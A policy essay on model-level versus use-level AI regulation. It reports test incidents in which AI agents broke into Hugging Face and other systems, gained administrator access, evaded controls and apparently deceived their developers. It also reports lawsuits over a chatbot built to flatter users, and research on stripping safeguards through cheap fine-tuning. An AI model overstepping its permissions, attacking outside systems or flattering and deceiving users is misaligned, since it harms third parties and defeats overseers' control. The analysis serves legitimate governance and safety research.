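AISI concludes that harm can now come from capable agents in internal research settings as well as from people who misuse public models. The incidents are stronger evidence of this for hacking tests than for everyday office work. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to conduct a cyberattack, and AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. The Medicare case is a partial exception because the model's task was to research healthcare costs, although what it reached was much less sensitive than Hugging Face's credentials.

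### Theft, hidden tendencies and deliberate misuse

The risk of someone stealing a model's parameters is the clearest reason to place a duty on developers. An employer that uses a model over the internet never holds its parameters, so a rule on hiring tools cannot make the employer protect them. Only the developer and the firms that store or run the model for it can protect them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure during the July tests. The company has since tightened control over access to its models' parameters.

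Developers have a commercial reason to protect a model worth billions of dollars. But a thief could use a stolen model to harm other people far more than the theft harms the developer, so developers may invest too little in security if that is their only reason.

Hidden tendencies are a less one-sided case, because developers can miss them too. An employer is unlikely to discover that a model will attack a stranger's computer when it gets stuck, but Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal misbehaviour this severe either. When the company later simulated part of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* explains that such tendencies are hard to find because testers have to establish what a model will do when it has the opportunity, rather than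 just what it can do.

Telling the model more about its situation may not solve the problem. Anthropic reran the Mythos 5 incident from various points, editing the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. The edits did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked significantly less often once Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

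A deployer can limit the effects of a model's tendency even if it cannot detect the tendency, for instance by restricting which files and networks an agent can reach. Safeguards in the finished product also help. Anthropic found that the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The developer is better placed to remove the tendency, but a rule on uses could require deployers to limit its effects.

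The last group is people who already intend to break the law. A rule against using AI to attack a power grid adds little to the existing law against attacking one. If the model is hosted, the developer or any other host can still cut off such users. A law could also require hosts to monitor for misuse without regulating how models are trained.

### Unreleased models in EU law

The EU's model-level rules also depend largely on release, so they may not cover the testing incidents. They normally apply only to a company that has placed its model on the EU market. The Act's definition of such a model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before release, and exempts models that serve only scientific research.

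Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may nevertheless cover models that a company never releases. Parts of the Act support this view. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to deal with systemic risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The preamble says that a developer's duties do not apply to a model it uses for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A research model might fail the first condition if it helps to build a later commercial model, or the second if it takes private data from another company.

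A preamble helps a court interpret a law but cannot create a duty by itself. The developer therefore seems to have the stronger argument when a model never reached the market.

The exemption for scientific research applies only if science is the model's sole purpose, and a company that trains models in order to sell their successors would struggle to show that. The exclusion for testing before release is more useful to a developer, but it does not cover testing in real-world conditions. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, which deals with medical AI, finds that the line between laboratory and real-world testing is blurred, for example when a simulated environment also contains live data. OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that they intended closed tests, and that a laboratory accident doesn't turn a test into a real-world trial.

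Anthropic released two of the models involved, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7, so it cannot argue that they never reached the market. It would have to rely on the exclusion for testing, and that argument would be much weaker for any test it ran after their release.

The European Commission has begun to examine these cases. Its AI Office sent both companies requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security. The Commission was still assessing the replies in early December, and formal investigations could open that month or in January.

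Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents at all. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, describes a theory that might avoid part of this dispute. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could then use the break-in as evidence that a company selling highly capable models in Europe had not assessed their risks properly, without having to treat the break-in itself as a prohibited act. The theory looks more promising for released models than for the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

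### What California and Congress would require

California's SB 53 explicitly covers a developer's internal use of its frontier models, whether or not it ever sells them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets, a large frontier developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use. The developer's published framework must also explain how it manages these risks, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

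The duty is narrow. The developer writes both the assessment and the summary, and only risks of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage count. A summary could lawfully omit the risk of a break-in on the scale of the one at Hugging Face.

SB 53's separate duty to report incidents would not clearly have applied either. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The rule on deception does not require an injury, but lawyers could argue at length about whether OpenAI's agents deceived the company when they got around its controls. The compute threshold is another obstacle. McCandlish has said that it kept the rules from covering an incident involving Hugging Face. In the Carnegie Endowment's report on implementing SB 53, Ziosi and co-authors say that California still needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

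In Congress, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to be able to slow or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. Its sponsors cited the Hugging Face breach when they introduced the bill on 23 July. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill requires reports only on incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI would therefore probably not have had to report the breach. The draft was dated 13 July, before the breach was public, which may explain the omission.

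### The developer as a user

Defenders of use-level regulation can reply that the law already covers a developer whose agent does damage. Breaking into other people's computers is a crime, and people who cause harm through carelessness can be liable for it. A developer that runs its own model is also a user, so the same laws apply to it.

Computer-crime law does not fit these incidents well. The main American statute punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, but nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic appears to have intended these break-ins. Australia's government has suggested a new offence for AI companies that fail to prevent harm, which would avoid the problem of intent.

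Negligence law fits better because it does not require intent. A claimant would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a kind of loss the law compensates. The warnings from late May onward would help show that OpenAI could have foreseen the breach in July, and its unused monitoring system would help show that a practical precaution existed. Every other developer has now had a warning too, so a similar accident in 2027 would be harder to excuse.

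The victim must first learn who was responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July. Anthropic did not discover Claude's part in the January incident until August, so it could not have told the victims before then. MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026) describes another breakout, not reported by OpenAI, that led to a hack of Wikipedia in Germany in the spring.

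Voluntary disclosure has left gaps. Casar's letter says OpenAI had still not stated how many times its models gained unauthorised internet access during training or testing. OpenAI commissioned outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research to study the Hugging Face breach, but asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic has given METR wider access to its transcripts and staff.

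General law therefore needs at least a duty to tell victims and the authorities. EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026) notes that Australia's review of the Medicare incident proposed duties to report misaligned behaviour by AI. Such a duty could apply to anyone whose AI agent enters a computer system without permission, whichever model the agent runs on, so it need not be a model-level rule.

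A use-level rule on dangerous tests would have an advantage over a rule on developers, because it would cover AISI and perhaps the partner that built Anthropic's tests. But legislators would have to decide which tests count. Many security firms use AI to look for weaknesses in their clients' networks, and a weak model that gets stuck is unlikely to invent false identities and press a stranger to accept its code. To spare those firms, legislators would probably limit the rule to tests of highly capable models, so whether it applied would depend on the model as well as the use.

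Developers hold some of the facts needed to judge whether general law plus a reporting duty would be enough. Regulators would need to know how many incidents victims discovered, how many developers reported promptly, and how many came to light only months later. They would also need to know whether courts award damages large enough to make better isolation and monitoring worth paying for. Bot Mutiny's tracker of incidents involving OpenAI's agents already includes a lawsuit over Hugging Face.

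OpenAI's conduct since July supports both sides. It paused some training and kept its largest planned run on hold, at significant cost and apparently without an order from any regulator. This shows that a company can respond strongly to an accident without a model-level rule. But OpenAI acted only after the break-in and almost two months of warnings. Such a delay may be acceptable when the damage is stolen credentials and deleted records, which money can largely put right. The case for duties before training or testing begins would be much stronger if investigators found near misses that could have killed people. AISI has said that in several of its own cases, only human vigilance kept the agents from succeeding.

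## Harms that rules on models do not reach

Rules on how developers train, test and guard frontier models might have prevented the break-ins of July 2026. They would do little for a job applicant rejected by a badly configured screening tool, or for a schoolgirl whose classmates use a website to make a fake nude picture of her. Such harms depend mostly on an employer's settings, a product's design or a small model that falls below every regulatory threshold.

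### The Workday case since 2024

Derek Mobley's suit against Workday has grown since Judge Lin let it proceed in 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed other applicants aged forty and over to join his age claim if Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened them and had not recommended them. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue, though not all of those employers used its AI features. Hoff's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the court also let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters in the state.

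One disputed tool, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a résumé with those in a job posting and rates the match strong, good, fair or low. Each employer decides whether to switch it on and how to use the ratings. The plaintiffs allege that a second tool learns from a company's current employees, in which case any bias in it would partly reflect that company's past hiring. Workday argued that the second tool's effect would vary with each employer's workforce. If so, testing the tool before sale could not have measured that effect.

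Judge Lin also said that Workday would not be liable if an employer alone chose the criteria and the software merely applied them. The software would then be like a spreadsheet that the employer used to sort applicants by age.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up that group and deny the plaintiffs a wider class action, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not.

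That comparison somewhat weakens the plaintiffs' case. But most job applications fail, so an applicant could hardly notice if a tool made rejection modestly more likely at some companies. Applicants' ages would help settle the matter, but Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include them. No court has yet found that the tools discriminate, and Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

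### One model, two cut-offs

Workday says its technology looks only at job qualifications, not at race, age or disability, according to ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'*. A tool that works this way can still leave one group with far fewer interviews.

Suppose a developer tests a model for bias before release. Changing the name on a résumé never changes the rating. The developer also runs a standard set of 1,000 résumés from each of two ethnic groups and gets these invented results:

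| Rating | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (4 points) | 300 | 200 |
| Good (3 points) | 200 | 300 |
| Fair (2 points) | 200 | 300 |
| Low (1 point) | 300 | 200 |

Both groups average 2.5 points, so the model passes. Two employers then use it, and each receives applicants just like those in the test. The first calls everyone rated good or strong, which is 50% of each group. The second has fewer vacancies and calls only those rated strong, which is 30% of Group A and 20% of Group B.

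Group B's rate at the second employer is two-thirds of Group A's. U.S. enforcement agencies generally treat a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's as evidence of discriminatory effect, though an employer can try to justify it. A third employer that called everyone rated fair or better would call 70% of Group A and 80% of Group B, so Group A would have the lower rate.

The developer could try a stricter test, adjusting the model until each group in the standard set had 250 people at every rating. Every cut-off would then give equal rates, but only for applicants who resemble the standard set. An employer that recruits through its current staff might attract applicants of whom 40% in Group A and 25% in Group B are rated strong. If it calls only the strong candidates, the two groups' rates will again differ.

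No further adjustment can remove the problem. If the model rates even one résumé from one group above one from the other, an employer could receive only résumés like those two and set its cut-off between them. It would then call everyone from the first group and nobody from the second. Only a model that gave every résumé the same rating would avoid this, and it would be useless for hiring. The selection rates depend on who applies and where the employer sets the cut-off, and the developer knows neither.

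The name test is still worth running, because a model that fails it treats identical candidates differently wherever an employer uses it. But finding the gap at the second employer requires testing the model with that employer's applicants and cut-off. Wang and colleagues make the same point about general-purpose models. They think testing a model by itself cannot adequately reveal concrete harms, because prompts, fine-tuning and users' habits all change how it behaves.

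### Systems that do one job

Some AI that affects people's lives contains no general-purpose model. An insurer can train a program on past claims to predict which drivers will have accidents. A face recognition system may learn only to judge whether two photographs show the same person. Neither generates language, images or video, so the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models would normally not cover them, however much computing their training took.

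Narrow systems are easier to test than general ones. According to Wang and colleagues, a developer can set aside data with known outcomes and check the system's predictions against them, and others can repeat the check. A general-purpose model has no single task to check, and common benchmark questions often have little in common with the work people give it.

Testing a narrow model does not show whether a particular use of it is safe. Suppose a face recognition system wrongly matches strangers once in every 100,000 comparisons. A thief who steals a phone protected by the system has a 1-in-100,000 chance of unlocking it. If the police use the same system to compare one image from a shop camera with 10 million photographs, they can expect about 100 false matches. A rule that protects those 100 people has to govern how officers search and what they must check before an arrest.

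### Websites that make fake nudes

In August 2024, San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu sued the operators of 16 websites that turn photographs of clothed women and girls into fake nudes. The sites had more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year, according to his office's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2024). The complaint alleges that the sites exploit openly released image models, which anyone can fine-tune on pornography. Some developers later added safeguards to new releases, but the earlier releases and their altered copies kept circulating.

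Fine-tuning of this kind can fall far below any compute threshold. Eight rented chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would perform about 2 × 10^21 operations in a week, or about one fifty-thousandth of California's threshold. At $2 an hour per chip, the week would cost roughly $2,700.

Existing laws on sexual images did apply to the people running the sites. One operator, Briver LLC, accepted a permanent ban on running such sites and agreed to pay $100,000 (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*, 2025). By February 2026 a second defendant had settled, and 11 of the sites had shut down, at least in California. City Attorney David Chiu expected default judgments against at least three more companies (Mantzarlis, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, 2026).

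Progress against fake nudes is slow, and the problem is large. Mantzarlis cites a survey for UNICEF in which 1.2 million children across 11 countries said someone had targeted them with a fake nude. Victims can rarely find out which website made a picture, and many operators are abroad or hide their names. Punishing users does not remove the tool either. Fortune (2024) reported that a Spanish juvenile court sentenced 15 pupils to a year's probation over fake nudes of their classmates, but that the tool they had used was still easy to find online.

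Wang and colleagues advise regulators to consider the whole "risk chain" behind a harmful use, which here includes firms that neither train the model nor run the website. Some domain registrars helped Chiu take sites down. *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (Tate, 2026) reports that the two companies received cease-and-desist letters in July 2026 about 13 apps in their stores. The stores still carried such apps in December. That month, *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, by the campaigner Sherman (2026), cited a Wired investigation that had found a network of more than 400 apps capable of making deepfakes.

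Large models can cause this harm too. People have used Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and children in photographs. Because xAI hosts Grok, the company can block such requests for every user at once.

A rule on one use can also be too broad. Masnick and Moody's *nudification* includes a criticism of Minnesota's law against nudification tools. The law counts the inner thigh as an intimate part and applies even if the person pictured consented. Musk's side has challenged the law on free-speech grounds. In September 2026 a judge ruled against Musk's side, partly because it had waited almost three months to sue.

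### When the developer also runs the chatbot

In the San Francisco case, some companies trained the image models and others ran the websites. OpenAI trains its models and runs ChatGPT itself. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued it in separate state courts. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be too agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They say ChatGPT has reinforced delusions, given dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged users to harm themselves or others. They also accuse the company of misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety.

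The suits rely on consumer protection laws, which apply whatever the size of the model. A firm could build a companion chatbot with the same faults on a model far below every compute threshold.

The alleged faults are hard to assign to either the model or the product. A chatbot can become too agreeable because its developer rewarded flattering answers in training, or because the product's instructions are to keep the user talking. In its reply, OpenAI mentions safeguards of both kinds. Parental controls and break reminders are part of the product, while what the company calls "age-appropriate model protections" seem to involve the model. If an independent firm ran a companion app on OpenAI's model, a court might have to work out which company caused a harmful answer. In the ChatGPT cases, a court can order OpenAI to fix the problem in either place.

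The states also challenge how OpenAI develops its models. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), they accuse the company of creating rogue models that hacked other companies and lied to users. In some of the suits, they ask for limits on developing self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. A consumer protection law with no rules on training could therefore restrict it. Judges may hesitate to order such limits, because a company can correct a misleading statement about safety without changing how it trains its next model.

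Florida, which sued OpenAI in June, made at least one much narrower demand. It asked a court to stop the company from collecting certain data from children under 13 without parental consent, as Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports.

The eight states have not yet proved their allegations, which may all concern events before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. In October the advocacy group Common Sense Media said some of that version's protections did not work as intended. The states have an encouraging precedent in Meta, which agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state and to stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. But 42 attorneys general had sued Meta in 2023, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), so children waited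 about three years for those protections.

### Harm that builds up one person at a time

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois count only damage from a single incident, so a harm can exceed their $1 billion threshold in total and still not be covered. If a biased hiring tool kept a million applicants out of work a little longer and each lost $2,000, the losses would total $2 billion. These laws would not cover them, because the losses come from a million separate decisions and discrimination is not among the kinds of harm the laws include.

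Maldonado argues in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that frontier laws should be kept for exceptional dangers. She would leave discrimination, surveillance and misuse of data to rules on how people use AI, such as those in Colorado, Illinois and California.

The EU's model rules come closer to addressing everyday harms, because the EU's code of practice lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most capable models must examine. That could include a chatbot that manipulates users on a large scale, but the duties would not apply to a companion app built on a small model.

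### What upstream measures can still do

Most supporters of model-level rules do not claim that those rules cover these harms. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately left narrow tools out of their proposal, and Jeremie Harris wanted separate rules for applications. Leaving insurance scores out of a law on frontier models does not make the law defective. The examples in this section are a good argument against relying on model-level rules alone, but not against having them.

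Measures early in the supply chain can also reduce some everyday harms. The developer of an image model can remove pornography and child sexual abuse material from the training data, so that the released model is worse at producing nudes. Website operators can train the ability back in, and Chiu's office says that bad actors have trained image models on such material. But doing so takes data, skill and money. Training a language model to flatter people less would help every companion app built on it, unless the app's maker reversed the change.

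Researchers could test how much filtering helps by measuring what it costs to give a filtered and an unfiltered image model the same ability to produce nudes, using legal pictures of consenting adults. If filtering raised the cost from $2,700 to $200,000, many operators would probably give up, but few would if the cost rose only to $5,000. Evidence from lawsuits could also show which models the websites use and whether operators keep using old, unfiltered releases.

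For hiring tools, researchers could measure the gap in interview rates between demographic groups before and after a vendor changes its model, at employers that keep their cut-offs and recruitment the same. They could do the same at employers that change their cut-offs while the model stays the same. If the gap shifts a lot when the model changes, that would strengthen the case for bias duties on developers, even though no test of the model itself can guarantee equal selection rates.

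A similar experiment would work for chatbots. Testers posing as teenagers could hold the same conversations with several companion apps built on one model, then with one app running on several models. In OpenAI's hacking tests, the instructions and software around ChatGPT made more than a hundredfold difference. If product design has a similarly large effect on how chatbots treat lonely children, regulators would protect more children by inspecting apps than by inspecting models.

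## Models modified after release and exemptions for open source

The websites in San Francisco's lawsuit allegedly rely on image models that people altered after the developers released them. Such changes are a problem for both rules on models and rules on uses. A developer can test a model carefully and still know little about how it will behave after someone else trains it further. A rule on uses may not cover the person who altered the model, since that person can publish it without using it themselves. A vendor might then build an ordinary product on the altered version without knowing that its safeguards were gone.

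Lawmakers must decide when the original developer stops being responsible for a modified model. They must also decide whether to reduce the duties of developers who give their models away, even though those developers cannot supervise or recall the copies.

### Four ways to change a model

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters through further training, for example on a hospital's discharge letters. Merging combines the parameters of two or more models, often by averaging them, and needs hardly any computing power. Distillation trains a separate "student" model to imitate the original, which stays unchanged. A firm can also connect a model to tools without changing its parameters. These tools include search engines and software that lets the model carry out tasks by itself.

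Most legal tests for modified models measure compute, which is a poor guide to how much a change matters. Merging two models or adding a tool can alter what a model does with almost no further training.

### California's limit on derivatives

SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, would have made developers answer for many altered copies. According to the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a "covered model derivative" could be any of four things:

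- an unmodified copy of a covered model;
- a copy that someone had altered by means other than fine-tuning;
- a copy that someone had fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations;
- a copy that someone had combined with other software.

The original developer's duty of reasonable care extended to these derivatives. A firm that reached the compute threshold and spent more than $10 million doing so had created a new covered model and took on the duties itself.

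According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, an earlier draft of the bill made the original developer responsible for modifications that used less than 25% of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that threshold would have been 2.5 × 10^25, close to the fixed limit in the final bill. For a model trained with ten times as much compute, it would have been 2.5 × 10^26, making the original developer responsible for much heavier modifications than the final bill's limit did.

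The final bill also had a gap, because it applied the $10 million condition to fine-tuned derivatives as well as to new covered models. At $2 an hour for a chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, $10 million pays for about 7.2 × 10^24 operations. Read literally, the bill treated a copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million as neither a new covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative, although the copy might have become a derivative once somebody combined it with other software. This was probably a drafting slip, though a company in court would surely have cited the wording. The bill required developers to explain how their tests dealt with later modifications, which it defined to include removing safeguards, and that is usually cheap.

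For models with added tools, the developer's responsibility under the bill would have depended on whether the model had materially contributed to the other software's ability to cause harm. The developer might have been responsible if the model planned an attack, but not if a hacking program did all the damage and the model only wrote the program's progress reports.

### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The usual sign of such a change is that the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original training.

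A firm that modifies a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than 10^25 operations, a third of the original figure. If the firm can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the guidelines instead use a third of the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A firm that uses 5 × 10^24 operations would therefore become a provider only if it could do neither. Developers can prevent this by publishing their models' training compute.

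A new provider's duties normally cover only the modification. The provider must document what it changed and summarise the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The new provider must then notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks, like any other frontier developer.

The Commission uses a fraction because training on the same amount of text takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed limit would treat large and small models differently. It also argues that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such a heavy modification will change the systemic risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of lighter modifications.

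Modifications that use much less compute can also be dangerous. Suppose the model in the example has 250 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on 300 million tokens would take about 4.5 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/22,000 of the amount that would make the modifier a provider. That may be more than enough to undo a trained refusal, because refusal training suppresses certain answers but leaves the underlying knowledge in the model. Another firm might use 1.1 × 10^25 operations to improve the model's Finnish and Hungarian, and become the provider of a model that is hardly more dangerous than before.

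The rule also works awkwardly when several firms modify a model in turn. If four firms each add 3 × 10^24 operations, they add 1.2 × 10^25 in all, but none of them exceeds the one-third threshold alone. Merging can have the opposite effect, because the guidelines add together the training compute of the merged models. Averaging two models of 6 × 10^24 operations gives a total of 1.2 × 10^25, so a small company could apparently create a model with presumed systemic risk in an afternoon without training anything.

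| Change to a large model | SB 1047 | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning below the limit | Original developer responsible, though perhaps not for cheap fine-tuning | No new provider; responsibility unclear |
| Fine-tuning above the limit | Firm that fine-tuned it responsible | Firm that fine-tuned it becomes a provider |
| Merging | Probably a derivative | Compute of the merged models added together |
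| Distillation | Student is not a copy, so not a derivative | Teacher's own training compute left out of the student's total |
| Adding tools | A derivative | No training compute, so normally no new provider of the model |

The guidelines acknowledge that few modifications meet the one-third test and describe it as mainly for the future. The European Commission's later answers to common questions use the same fraction, but still say that the approach may change as technology develops. Because the guidelines are not binding and the fraction is only an indication, the Commission could argue that a small modification had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. That argument would be harder to win because the Commission's *General FAQ* tells companies that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically above one third.

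It is unclear who is responsible for a modification that falls below the threshold. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) finds that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify this, but interprets them as implying that the original provider stays responsible, even for changes somebody else made. That is workable when the developer hosts the fine-tuning on its own servers, but the developer of an open-weight model may never learn that a modified version exists. Hacker, a legal scholar, calls the legal position of firms that customise models highly uncertain, although the practice is common in fields from finance to medicine. Article 25 moves duties to firms that modify high-risk systems, but it does not cover a model that has no sensitive purpose.

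### How long safeguards last

A rule that makes developers responsible for later changes to their models is fair only if the developers can do something about those changes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people can remove safeguards from open-weight models much more easily than from closed ones. Many users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove them, and the report's main concern is determined attackers.

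Developers usually add safeguards after the main training, by teaching a model to refuse requests or by trying to suppress what it knows. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that even the best suppression methods have resisted only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning in tests by outsiders. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), which reviews fifteen defences, points out that the attacker decides how long to continue. A defence that fails after 1,000 steps is little better than one that fails after 100, because few attackers able to run 100 steps would be unable to run 1,000.

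Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They filtered out biology text that could help with weapons as well as medicine, trained the models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, and then tried to restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added later. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities, and filtering added less than 1% to the training compute.

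Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia articles also weakened the added safeguards, but it had no such effect on the filtered models. Without filtering, honest downstream firms could make a model more dangerous by accident.

Even the longest of these attacks used only about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is little, and that anyone able to start fine-tuning could probably afford to continue. They think attackers might have more trouble getting good data. The harmless biology dataset and tests used in the study cost more than $200,000, according to their creators.

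Filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool. No defence or combination of defences withstood every attack the researchers tried. Filtering also seems to work better for scientific knowledge than for general behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful content, and found that they were not consistently harder to corrupt than unfiltered ones.

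In October 2026, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* disputed the main result, that filtering makes a model resist tampering. It argues that the apparent resistance was an artefact of parameterisation, the way numbers represent a model. Two models with different numbers can give the same answers but change differently under further training. With few resources, the researchers gave an unfiltered model the same apparent resistance by changing its parameterisation. They conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance of its own.

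A month later, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, reported that developers could improve on filtering by suppressing a subject during the main training. In their largest models, which had a billion parameters, restoring medical knowledge to the level of an unfiltered model took more than twenty times as much text as after filtering alone. Their measure is also the amount of fine-tuning needed, so the October objection could apply here too.

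Other work is more favourable to filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which filtering took orders of magnitude more compute to undo than other safeguards did, and removed more of the unwanted ability in larger models. The largest model in those studies had 5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Developers of biological models already rely on filtering. The makers of Evo 2 excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data before anyone had tested how well filtering resists tampering in such models.

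For now, filtering the training data is the most promising safeguard against dangerous knowledge in an open-weight model, but regulators should not accept it as proof that a release is safe. To resolve the dispute over whether filtering lasts, independent teams could use methods of their own choosing to try to restore the same knowledge in much larger filtered and unfiltered models. If filtering does last, the case for duties on developers is stronger, because only the firm that trains a model can leave something out of its training data. Those duties would have to begin before release, while the firm can still filter the data.

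### What the EU waives for open models

The AI Act exempts developers of some open models from keeping technical documentation for regulators, preparing documentation for firms that build on the model, and appointing a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere. They must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

The European Commission justifies the exemption by saying that open models contribute to research and innovation, and that publishing a model's parameters and architecture already makes it fairly transparent. But the parameters don't show what data the developer used or whether it respected copyright, so the two duties about data still apply.

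The waiver does not apply to models with systemic risk. Neither reason for the waiver would justify excusing the developer from testing whether the model can help with a weapon, and publishing the parameters makes any danger harder to control. A developer that trains an open model with 9 × 10^24 operations can normally use the waiver, but one that uses 1.1 × 10^25 must meet the same requirements as the developer of a closed model, including those for documentation.

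Putting the parameters online is not enough to qualify. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the developer must also publish information on its architecture and use. The developer may not make money from access to it. The guidelines apply these conditions quite strictly:

| Licence term or business practice | Can the developer use the waiver? |
|---|---|
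| Users must credit the developer or share modified versions on the same terms | Yes |
| Proportionate ban on uses that seriously threaten safety or fundamental rights | Yes |
| Optional paid support or a premium version | Yes |
| Research or non-commercial use only | No |
| Separate licence for products with more than a set number of users | No |
| Model available only on the developer's own paid or advertising-funded site | No |
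| Collection of users' personal data for purposes other than security | No |

Many models described as open would therefore fail the test. Others have no clear licence. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) cites an earlier finding that only 37.8% of models on the sharing platform Hugging Face declared a machine-readable licence. Most are probably too small or specialised to count as general-purpose models, but a developer whose model does count would struggle to claim the waiver without a clear licence.

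### Size thresholds in the American states

California, New York and Illinois mainly protect small developers through their thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. A university that trains a modest model is exempt whether or not it publishes the parameters. These states therefore avoid arguments about which licences count as open.

The three state laws can produce very different results from EU law. A company that openly releases a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations must meet the EU's strictest duties for that model, but the model doesn't bring the company under any of the state laws. If the company instead trains the model with 2 × 10^26 operations and earns $2 billion a year, it has the same state duties as a competitor with a closed model.

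According to CSIS, the California and New York laws place duties only on model developers. So someone who cheaply fine-tunes an open frontier model has no duties under either law. Size thresholds protect hobbyists well, but they also exempt a hobbyist who publishes a frontier model with its safeguards removed.

### Why openness helps and why it is hard to undo

Supporters of open release value the scrutiny it allows. Outsiders can examine a model's parameters, repeat a developer's tests and look for flaws the developer missed. Much of the research on safeguards depends on this access, and O'Brien and colleagues released their own models so others could continue the work.

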